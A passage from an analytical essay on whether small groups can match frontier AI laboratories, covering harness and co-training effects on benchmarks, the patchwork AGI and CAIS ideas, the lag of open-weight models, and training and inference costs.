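| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Across 13 models, those with a higher index tended to lose less. The index accounts for about 30% of the variation in the losses (R² = 0.304). If there were no real relationship, a trend at least this strong would appear about 5% of the time (p = 0.051). The result is suggestive, but adding one more model could easily strengthen or weaken the trend.

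The large losses are probably not due to chance. The solve rates are all multiples of 0.2%, so each probably comes from 500 graded runs. With that many runs, chance would typically move the difference between two scores by about 3 points. A loss of 9.8 points is much larger than that, while Opus's gain of 3.4 could easily be noise. A ceiling effect doesn't explain the pattern either, since Terra had a higher native score than Opus and still lost almost ten points.

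The trend's meaning is less clear. Terra and Muse Wonder are almost equal on the index, but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder 0.8. Terra may be a special case, because OpenAI presents it as a cheap model for high-volume office work. Anthropic made the two strongest models in the table, so the trend may partly reflect the company rather than model strength. Each company's native harness is also different. If Claude Code suited Ramp's tasks badly, Opus would score no worse without it, even if a better harness could have raised its score. Models from one company usually share a harness and much of their training, so these 13 models give less evidence than 13 unrelated ones would.

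A deeper problem with using these data for the absorption argument is that they don't distinguish between two reasons a weak model might lose ten points in the generic harness. The model might need help that the generic harness doesn't give, or it might have trouble with any harness other than the native one its maker trained it for. Telling these apart would require testing the weak model in a good harness that its maker didn't write.

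Snowflake ran a test close to this on 65 changes to its own code, with three attempts at each. Its experimental harness lets the agent call file, shell and database operations as Python functions inside a single tool. With the strong model Opus 5, it passed about as often as Claude Code and Cursor but cost less. With the cheaper Haiku 5.5, it passed more often than Claude Code. Anthropic makes both models and Claude Code, so the weaker model did better outside its maker's harness. That favours the first explanation, that weak models need more help. But Snowflake was testing its own product on its own code. Opus 5 in the experimental harness also solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once, so there was little room for any harness to do better with it.

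How much of a pipeline's benefit a better model seems to absorb also depends on whether the benefit is measured in points gained or failures removed. On ARC-AGI-2, Imbue's pipeline added 27 points to Gemini 3 Flash's 34% but only 7 to the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro's 88%. Yet it removed about 42% of Flash's failures and 59% of Pro's. For someone who needs a system that almost never fails, the pipeline was at least as useful with the better model. Sutton's argument doesn't count against Imbue's method, because it is a form of search that generates and tests programs.

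If weaker models do benefit more from harnesses, small groups have a reason to keep working on them, because they often use cheap models to save money. But they would mostly be catching up with the best models at a lower price. To get ahead of the laboratories, they need to improve on the strongest model available, which an ordinary coding harness seems to help least.

### Training the model for its own harness

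Laboratories have a second advantage, co-training, which doesn't depend on absorption. In co-training, a company trains a model inside the harness that the model will be sold with. The model attempts many tasks with that harness's tools, and training strengthens whatever leads to success. For example, the model adapts to the harness's format for file edits or its way of shortening a long history. Some of what it learns is no use in a harness that does these things differently.

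Absorption and co-training help the laboratories for opposite reasons. Under absorption, harnesses stop mattering and everyone gets much the same results from a thin one, so strong models should score about equally in native and generic harnesses. Under co-training, the harness can matter as much as ever, but the best one for a model comes from the company that trained it, so models should continue to score higher in their native harnesses.

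A test in December 2025 seemed to show such a lead. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), by the Princeton researchers behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, describes it. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data of a published scientific paper and requires it to install everything, run the code and answer questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, a standard harness the researchers had written to compare models under the same conditions. Then Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told them that the model did far better in Claude Code, and they confirmed his results.

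| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

After the researchers corrected grading errors, Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code rose to 95%. The fair comparison is still between 78% and 42%, because both scores come from the old grading.

The Princeton group wasn't sure what caused the gap but offered two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had worked well for weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. The second would be absorption, and would fit Brown's remark that old scaffolding makes reasoning models worse. Either would explain why Opus 4.5 did worse in CORE-Agent than the older Opus 4.1, but not why Sonnet 4, which belongs to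 the earlier generation, also gained 14 points in Claude Code.

The result therefore doesn't prove that co-training caused the difference, or show that only Anthropic could have written a harness that good. For that, the researchers would have needed to run Opus 4.5 in another modern harness from outside the company. METR made a similar comparison on software tasks, where Opus 4.5 did about as well in a plain loop as in Claude Code. That makes it more likely that CORE-Agent was limiting the model's performance, although reproducing a scientific paper is a different kind of work.

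Later models show little sign of programming better in their own developer's (native) harness. Arjmandi found differences of about one point between native and independent harnesses, with wide margins of error. According to Latent Space, Opus 4.6 scored 2.5 points higher in Claude Code than in the generic SWE-Agent on Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, while GPT-5.2 did better in the generic harness. The first part of that benchmark has 124 questions, so if the comparison used those, 2.5 points is about three questions. Tunguz, in *aftermarket harnesses*, reports a test in which Opus 4.7 scored 87.2% in Claude Code and 91.1% in Cursor.

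In the study cited by Liu and Han, by contrast, some models scored up to 29 points lower outside the harness their makers had tuned them for. The size of the effect probably depends on how narrowly a company trains its models. OpenAI said it had trained its early coding model codex-1 in "a variety of environments". McAteer takes OpenAI's account of codex-1 as evidence that training has moved inside the harness, but such variety should make a model less dependent on any one environment. A laboratory that rents its models to many customers has a reason to train them this way, because customers run them in their own harnesses.

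The Princeton group expects co-training to shift influence from independent developers back to the laboratories. Independent developers would have to keep adapting their software to each new release, while the laboratory could change both the model and the harness. This advantage would matter even if scores were usually close, because the laboratory can adapt the model and harness to each other before anyone else has the model.

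One remedy for outsiders is to copy the lab's own harness. Cherny told Latent Space that there is nothing very secret in Claude Code's source and that anyone can decompile it. A small group that copies its tools and formats gets most of the benefit of whatever training Anthropic has done to fit the model to them, but so does every other customer who copies them. The group may also have to copy them again soon, since Cherny said his team had been rewriting Claude Code from scratch about every three or four weeks.

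## Could general ability first appear in a network nobody designed?

Laboratories and small groups both set out to build a particular system. General ability might instead first appear in a network of AI agents with thousands of owners, none of whom meant to build anything general. No single person or organization would then have built the first AGI.

### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019) proposed a version of this idea before ChatGPT existed, in *Reframing Superintelligence*. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), many AI systems each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, and together they come to cover almost everything people want done. One of these tasks is making new AI systems, so if no existing service covers a request, a development service produces one that does. Drexler therefore counts the whole collection as generally intelligent,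 although no system in it needs to be. In slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he wrote that the C in CAIS ("comprehensive") serves the same purpose as the G in AGI ("general").

He bases part of his case on how people organise work. A company that runs a chemical plant needs organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, financial management and customer relations. People learn these subjects separately because each depends little on the others, and whoever coordinates the work needs only some knowledge of each. A single system that did all four jobs would have to reproduce these divisions internally, where nobody could see them.

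Drexler expects AI research to follow the same pattern. The research consists of tasks such as designing chips, devising training algorithms and writing benchmarks, none of which requires competence at everything. As AI systems take over human tasks, including these, the technology can improve faster and faster without any one system rewriting itself. The finished services don't change, so developers can test them before release.

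He suggests matching requests with services by a method that neural networks already use. Software turns every task and service into a long list of numbers, placing similar ones close together, and sends each request to the nearest service. If no service is near, the development service has a new one to build.

Some of Drexler's argument looks weaker now. He thought it would be surprising if one network design were best for playing Go, recognising faces and translating English into French. He also found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. Language models now translate, write programs and answer chemistry questions with one set of parameters. But a general model can still do a narrow job. A firm can have one copy write code and another review it, and dividing the work this way may make it cheaper or easier to check.

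### The patchwork hypothesis

Five researchers at Google DeepMind have since applied the idea to agents that run on language models. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call it the patchwork AGI hypothesis. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform, and argue roughly as follows:

1. The abilities of agents are uneven. A model can reason at PhD level on a hard problem and fail an easy one, and a harness written for one field may make an agent worse in others.
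2. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper agents that are good enough, and specialists appear to serve them.
3. Shared communication protocols let agents find one another and pass on work.
4. A network of such agents may therefore cover the full range of human tasks before any single agent does.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of standard protocols may matter as much for general ability as improvements in the agents themselves. They cite Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), published in 2024, which gives agents a common format for connecting to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which does the same for requests from one agent to another. Linking every pair among 100 agents would take 4,950 separate connectors without a common format, but only 100 with one.

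They illustrate the hypothesis with a financial report. Agent A receives a request for the report and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to find trends in the figures, and agent A combines the results. The group can produce the report, although no member could do so alone.

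This job doesn't really need four agents, because one agent in an ordinary harness can have tools for searching, reading documents and running code. The agents need one another to write the report only because nobody gave any one of them all three tools. A stronger example would involve something that an owner can't simply install, such as a hospital's patient records, a bank's authority to move money, or a model trained on private data.

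The network could become general slowly, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, if someone introduces a better orchestrator, a program that divides up tasks and assigns them to agents. It might not need an orchestrator if agents can buy skills from each other directly. Tomašev and colleagues also allow the network to include people, as long as the people do only narrow or physical jobs and the agents set the objectives. They count this as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, because a group of agents with enough human help could do almost anything, which would make the idea trivial.

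### How would anyone notice?

An ordinary AGI could take a test, but a network has no obvious moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for several signs:

- Groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, in enough fields to count as general.
- The hardest tasks that the best groups can complete keep getting more complex.
- New combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability at a rising rate.
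- Some agents settle into stable groups that exchange large amounts of information.

Each is difficult to apply. To show that no member could have solved a task alone, someone has to test each member with the same tools and as much computation as the whole group used. Teams often lose their apparent advantage then, as Tran and Kiela found with equal token budgets. The records of who exchanged what with whom would be spread over thousands of companies. A stable group of agents that interact often might also just belong to an airline and the travel agencies that sell its tickets.

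Suppose a network had a specialist agent for every human task and only forwarded each request to the right one. The main criterion would exclude this network, because it would never solve a task that no member could solve. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that such an "archipelago" of experts would be genuine general intelligence, because human intelligence also consists mostly of expertise in particular fields. Under that standard, a network could qualify much sooner.

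The two standards give different results when a task is new. An archipelago has no expert for it, while a group that can combine its members' skills might be able to do it. Drexler's development service would make a new expert, but doing so on demand may be the hardest service to provide. If a network relied on a single frontier model to make new experts, much of its generality would come from that model.

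### Different agents or copies?

Tomašev and colleagues' argument depends on the agents being different, since each has to supply what others lack. But they also list as an advantage that the agents may be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. That similarity also limits what the agents can add to one another.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report, describes specialisation in current groups of agents as often superficial. Developers give copies of a general model different instructions, and the gains often come from having many copies work at once. The report treats it as an open question how far a group of identical models can become more intelligent than its members.

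Working in parallel saves time but doesn't necessarily extend what the group can do. If the best model handles 90 of 100 kinds of task, a thousand copies will finish those sooner and probably still fail at most of the other ten. Using models from several makers helps only somewhat, because different models tend to fail on the same problems, as Iyengar's data showed.

Copies of a model can still differ in what they have access to. An exporter's agent might ask a customs broker's agent to clear a shipment and a bank's agent to finance it. All three could run on the same model and still need each other, because each firm holds its own records and permissions. Together they could complete a shipment that none of them could complete alone. However, a single agent with all three firms' passwords could do it too, so the network would make the model more useful but not more capable.

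Agents with separately trained models could have real differences in skill. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to prove that a system of such specialists beats a single model. They measure a task's complexity by its dimension, roughly the number of independent quantities that determine the right answer. The whole task has dimension *D*, and the part that each of *K* specialists learns has dimension at most *d*, which is much smaller. With *N* training examples, the single model's error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/D) and the specialists' combined error in proportion to K × N^(−1/d).

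Suppose *D* is 20, *d* is 5 and there are ten specialists. Ignoring constant factors, the single model's error is 0.50 with a million examples and the specialists' is 0.63. With ten billion examples, the errors are 0.32 and 0.10. The specialists are therefore less accurate when data are scarce and much more accurate when data are plentiful. Liao and colleagues call the advantage exponential. The number of examples needed does grow exponentially with the dimension, but for a fixed problem the specialists' error only falls as a larger power of *N* than the single model's.

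The result depends on the strong assumptions that somebody has divided the world's tasks perfectly and that a router sends nearly every request to the right specialist. The calculation of the effect of routing mistakes also assumes that the specialists' subjects don't overlap, so learning one can't help with another. The most important assumption is that the single model gets no information about how tasks divide and has to learn as if all 20 dimensions mattered for every task.

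A laboratory can get much of the benefit of specialists within a single model. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each piece of text to a few of many small sub-networks. Drexler cites an early translation system of this type in which the sub-networks came to specialise without anyone assigning them subjects. Liao and colleagues accept that this is a form of routing and treat its success as support for their theory. The proof concerns specialists that learn from their own training data, so it doesn't show the same advantage for copies of one rented model with different prompts.

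### Passing work between strangers

Errors compound when agents hand work to one another, as they do over the steps of a single run. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams of agents did slightly worse than single agents on average, though they did much better on some tasks.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to an open network. The researchers gave all the agents the same tools, which removed the advantage that agents with different owners would have. They also fixed the total token budget, whereas a customer can spend more on an important job. But they made teamwork easier than it would be in an open network by arranging every team in advance. Strangers' agents would also have to find one another, agree on a price and decide whom to trust.

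Liao and colleagues admit that systems of many agents often fail, and blame the way the agents are arranged. In their model, each link can enlarge or shrink the errors it receives. If five links in a row each enlarge an error by 30%, it grows to 3.7 times its original size. A check that then removes 70% of the error brings it back to about 1.1 times the original. They therefore recommend critics at the end of long chains, and votes or verification before critical decisions. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, agrees that coordination is the main thing missing from current AI. He proposes software that connects a task to the relevant knowledge, checks that the reasoning supports the answer, keeps track of earlier commitments and determines when to stop a debate. He still considers the underlying language model necessary.

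Both papers argue for careful design, which poses a problem for the idea that a network could become general without a designer. Markets offer a partial answer. No one designs the whole chain of suppliers behind a car, but each buyer inspects what it buys and stops dealing with bad sellers. The same process would work for agents wherever a buyer can easily check the result, but elsewhere a bad seller could stay in business for a long time.

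### When the generalist gets cheap

Specialists have a market only while a general model costs noticeably more. Genewein and colleagues cite two estimates of how fast the price of a fixed level of performance has been falling since 2023, one of five- to tenfold a year and the other of thirteenfold on average. Specialists get cheaper as well, so whether they keep a market depends largely on the cost of finding them and checking their work.

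Suppose a general model costs 20 cents per task and a specialist costs 1 cent, but finding the specialist and checking its answer adds 5 cents. The specialist is still cheaper, at 6 cents in total. If both models' prices fall tenfold but the extra 5 cents doesn't change, the general model costs 2 cents and the specialist 5.1 cents in total. Protocols could preserve the specialists' market by reducing that extra cost too. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to remain slightly cheaper even if frontier models become much cheaper, but a slightly lower price won't cover much searching or checking.

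They also think the network could grow suddenly. When electricity and computers were new, firms spent years reorganising before productivity rose, and the same may happen with agents. If standards then bring the cost of using an agent close to zero, adoption could be very fast. But cheap, easy connections also help developers give one general model every tool it needs, so they don't favour networks alone.

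The hypothesis also depends on timing, because it concerns where general ability appears first. A network that includes the best available model can do at least as much as that model, because it can send the model every task. The hypothesis matters only if the network can do much more than the model, and keeps that lead long enough to become general before the model does. Tomašev and colleagues put most models' time horizon on software tasks at under three hours. METR has since put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Better models improve the network's members, but they also leave fewer tasks that need more than one member.

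### Designers, owners and suppliers

"A network nobody designed" says nothing about who owns the agents or who makes the models inside them. These can vary separately:

| System | Who designs the whole? | Who owns the parts? | Who supplies the models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's own team of agents | The laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory |
| Land's puzzle solver | Land | Land, apart from the rented models | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic |
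| An open network of rented models | Nobody | Thousands of firms | Perhaps three laboratories |
| An open network of downloaded models | Nobody | Thousands of firms | Makers of open-weight models |

Even in the last two cases, people design important pieces. Anthropic and Google wrote the two protocols that Tomašev and colleagues consider essential. If the network became general because somebody introduced a better orchestrator, that person would have assembled the first general system out of other people's parts, as the pipeline view predicts. A small group could do this. Only the gradual version, in which skills accumulate until the network covers everything, has no builder.

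A network with many owners doesn't necessarily produce many independent judgements. If five agents checking a result each miss a certain kind of mistake 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five miss it about 0.03% of the time. If they all run on the same model and share a blind spot, that figure could rise to almost 20%. A network with thousands of owners but three model suppliers may therefore produce closer to three independent judgements than thousands. The suppliers would also set the price of most of the network's work.

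Drexler thought that automated AI research could stay spread over many groups, but that one group might pull far ahead if progress became very fast and depended on private tools. Genewein and colleagues expect the work that today's models can do to become a commodity as it gets cheaper, with one supplier easy to exchange for another. This is a reason to expect the suppliers to matter less over time. They make an exception for work that needs the best models, such as defending computers against attackers who also have them.

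The hardest tasks may well be another exception. A network isn't general until it can do nearly everything people do, so when it becomes general depends on the hardest tasks, not on the thousands of ordinary ones that cheap agents can already handle. If the hardest tasks need the strongest models, even a network nobody designed would have to wait for a frontier laboratory to supply those models.

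## Can small groups get strong models without the frontier laboratories?

Small groups cannot afford to train models that compete with the best closed ones, though the final training run is a smaller part of the cost than it may seem. They can download open-weight models instead, but the best of these are several months behind the best closed models and also come from large companies.

### What it costs to train a frontier model

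Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, which it marks as speculative. It has no estimate for the closed models of 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive training run to date and finds that it has risen about tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. That chart also uses Epoch's data, so it can't show what the newest closed models cost to train.

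In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) convert operations into dollars by assuming an Nvidia chip that performs at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At a quarter of that speed, training Kimi K2.5 would have taken about 6.5 million chip-hours, or 27 days on 10,000 chips. At $2.25 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $15 million. Denain and Wu's ranges for speed and price give a cost between $7 million and $33 million. Poetiq, with six people, had raised three times the $15 million estimate.

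But most of the money goes on work before the final run. A company tests ideas at smaller scales, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The shares were 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. At those two companies' ratios, a $15 million final run implies roughly $65 million to $120 million of total spending on computing. That excludes salaries, and an earlier analysis by Epoch AI attributed 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model to research staff.

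Closed frontier models cost far more to develop than a good open-weight model. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The article estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. That $5.93 billion includes failed experiments and work on several models, so it isn't the cost of any one model. In the third quarter alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

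The laboratories also have far more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, and that Google DeepMind has between 1 million and 2.5 million. OpenAI's whole stock could in principle supply the chip-hours for Kimi K2.5's final training run in under four hours. Building a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. Even Anthropic relies on bigger companies, as Amazon and Google both invest in it and sell it computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

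### How far behind are the open models?

Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The average lag is more reliable than single models' scores, which are imprecise. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score.

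*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares open-weight models with frontier models on hacking tasks. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI puts less weight on this test because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

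Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several other measurements:

| Test | Published | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Models that fit on a consumer graphics card | August 2025 | up to a year |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | July 2026 | almost 7 months |
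| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch's index for hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap doesn't seem to be closing steadily. The lag AISI measured in 2026 was shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, but AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. When the two institutes later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder.

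For much ordinary work, a lag of several months may not matter. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. The lag matters more to a group that wants to be first. Poetiq and Land used the best closed models available and kept their leads for 21 and 59 days. If their pipelines had added the same advantage to a model four months older, the two would probably never have led.

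### Large companies make the open models too

The leading open-weight models come from Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of some smaller models. None of these companies is a small group, and any of them can stop publishing. Alibaba has released the weights of many Qwen models but offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API. Meta published the weights of Llama 3 but not those of Muse Spark.

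If all developers stopped releasing open models, small groups could keep using the ones they already had, but those models would fall behind. GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 and scored about 8 points higher on Epoch's index. At that rate, the groups would fall about a point further behind the frontier each month.

The open models may also depend on the closed ones. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. They also mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they give this little weight because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web. If open-weight developers do gain much from training on the laboratories' outputs, a small group that uses an open model still relies indirectly on the laboratories.

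### Can a pipeline make up the difference?

*Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, describes how the security company Hacktron tested this by running eight models in the same pipeline. The models had to find 15 security flaws in Fider, a small web application that collects users' suggestions. Fider's maintainers fixed the flaws after the models' training data ended, and the models had no internet access to look up the fixes. Hacktron also ran two of the models in their makers' own harnesses.

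| Model | Where it ran | Flaws found | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Hacktron | 11 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hacktron | 11 | 77% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Hacktron | 9 | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 (open) | Hacktron | 8 | 69% |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | Hacktron | 7 | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 7 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hacktron | 6 | 46% |
| Kimi K2.7 (open) | Hacktron | 6 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 5 | 43% |
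| MiniMax M3 (open) | Hacktron | 3 | 20% |

Two open-weight models in Hacktron's pipeline beat GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The pipeline view predicts this result, but one of the two, GLM-5.2, won only narrowly. Both GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 found seven flaws, and GLM-5.2 scored 11 points more only because it found one more critical flaw and one fewer medium one. The scores are consistent with weights of 5 for a critical flaw, 3 for a serious one and 1 for a medium one.

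Hacktron's pipeline helped GPT-5.5 even more, raising its score by 40 points and putting it 20 points ahead of the best open model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were the only models to find a critical flaw that let an attacker take over an account without logging in. A small group with a good pipeline can therefore beat a customer who uses a laboratory's model without a pipeline, but will probably lose to anyone who puts that model in an equally good one.

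The test has other weaknesses. Hacktron sells the pipeline, has a partnership with OpenAI, and had already used Fider to compare itself with competitors. Opus 4.8 also scored below the older Sonnet 4.6. Pedhapati and colleagues suspect that its safety restrictions limited it, or that it wrongly dismissed flaws it had found. The test also covers only fifteen flaws in one application, too few to rank models reliably.

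In *OpenJarvis*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) tried much smaller models that run on a user's own computer. They replaced Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a personal assistant, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters. On PinchBench, a set of personal assistant tasks, the score fell from 96.0% to 62.3%. They then adapted the prompts, tools, memory and runtime settings to the small model, without retraining it, and the score recovered to 88.4%. On the harder GAIA questions, the score fell from 58.0% to 19.2% and recovered only to 41.5%. They think GAIA needs more reasoning than a model of this size can do, however it is set up.

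A stronger model proposes these changes after reading records of the small model's runs and grouping the failures by cause. Each change targets one group. The system tests each change on held-out examples and keeps it if the score improves on the targeted group and falls by no more than 1% on any other. Qwen3.5-9B reached 100% on PinchBench when the system could also retrain it. Some of that gain may come from fitting the benchmark, since some of the examples came from standard benchmarks.

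Over eight benchmarks, the best local model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 80.3%, compared with 83.5% for Opus 4.6. On four of the eight, at least one local model equalled or beat the best cloud model, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared 11 local models with only three cloud models. The finished assistant doesn't contact a laboratory's servers, but setting it up did involve them, because the advisers in the main tests were all frontier models. Picking changes at random from the same catalogue gave results 14 points lower on average than using the advisers. A small group can therefore run its system independently, but much of the system's quality may still come from a laboratory's model.

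### Efficiency also helps the richest

Better methods let more groups afford a model of a given quality, and they also give everyone a better model for the same money. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. The largest investor therefore reaches each new ability first. Others follow as that ability gets cheaper, but by then the largest investor has moved on to newer ones.

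Suppose an ability requires 100 units of effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by efficiency. A laboratory can afford 50 physical units and a smaller developer 5. If efficiency starts at 1 and triples every year, the laboratory reaches 100 effective units after about eight months and the smaller developer after 2.7 years. By then, the laboratory has 1,000 effective units. The delay of 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3) depends only on the ratio of the two budgets and the rate at which efficiency grows.

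Both effects appear in Epoch's data. DeepSeek-V3.2 took about a fifth of GPT-4's estimated training compute and scores 20 points higher, while GPT-5 took about three times as much as GPT-4 and scores 24 points higher. But real followers catch up faster than the calculation predicts. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-5 took 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, which should mean a delay of about 2.2 years, but Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but even a large error wouldn't explain the whole difference. Denain and Wu suggest that followers save money by reading the leaders' publications, hearing rumours, training on the leaders' outputs, or simply learning that something is possible.

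The same distinction applies to pipelines, since a published harness helps both a small group running an open model and a laboratory running an unreleased one. The performance effect matters less for tasks with a ceiling. If Lean accepts a proof, it does not matter that a stronger model could have proved something harder. Cheaper methods therefore favour small groups on tasks with a fixed standard, and laboratories on tasks where success means being ahead of everyone else.

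### What a thousand tasks cost

A pipeline replaces training compute with inference compute, so its cost grows with the number of tasks. Poetiq's puzzle solver cost about $30 per task. At that rate, a thousand tasks would cost $30,000, which a small firm could afford, but a million would cost $30 million, about twice the estimated cost of Kimi K2.5's final training run. At that scale, it can be cheaper to train a model that needs fewer calls, but only a company with money for training can do so.

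Open-weight models can greatly reduce costs. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The first three rows below apply those ratios to the $30 task. The other rows assume that each task takes an hour, that a large open model needs eight rented chips at $2.25 an hour each, and that a small one runs on a $5,000 desktop computer using 7.5 cents of electricity an hour.

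| How the group runs the model | Per task | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an API | $30 | $30,000 |
| GLM-5.2 through an API | $12.10 | $12,100 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro through an API | $0.67 | $670 |
| Large open model on rented chips, one task at a time | $18 | $18,000 |
| Large open model on rented chips, ten tasks at once | $1.80 | $1,800 |
| Small open model on the group's own computer | $5.08 | $5,075 |

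Running a model locally saves money only if the hardware stays busy. The desktop needs six weeks for the first thousand tasks, but the next thousand cost only $75. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that local models cut the cost of a query about 800-fold, but they count only API fees, not hardware or electricity. The low prices also apply only to tasks that the cheaper model can do. For $30, a group could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which helps if the model sometimes succeeds and the group has a reliable way to check the results.

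Laboratories pay less for inference compute than their customers do. Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. At that average margin, a task that costs a customer $30 would cost Anthropic about $4.50, so $30,000 would pay for about 6,700 tasks at Anthropic's cost and 1,000 at the customer's price. Anthropic was spending about $30,000 on computing every 24 seconds in the third quarter of 2026. A small group will usually lose if solving a problem depends on who can afford the most attempts with the strongest model.

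### A network with seven million parameters

A group can also avoid large models and train a small one for a single job. The best-known recent example is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau developed at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal and described in *Less is More* (2025). It has 7 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Qwen3.5-9B. It solved 45% of the test puzzles on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, more than much larger models such as DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Less is More* won first prize for papers in the 2025 ARC Prize.

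The network makes up for its size by repeating itself. Chollet and colleagues quote a description of the procedure:

1. The network starts with the puzzle, a first answer, and a set of internal numbers that serve as working notes.
2. It revises the notes several times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the notes themselves.
3. It uses the notes to revise the answer.
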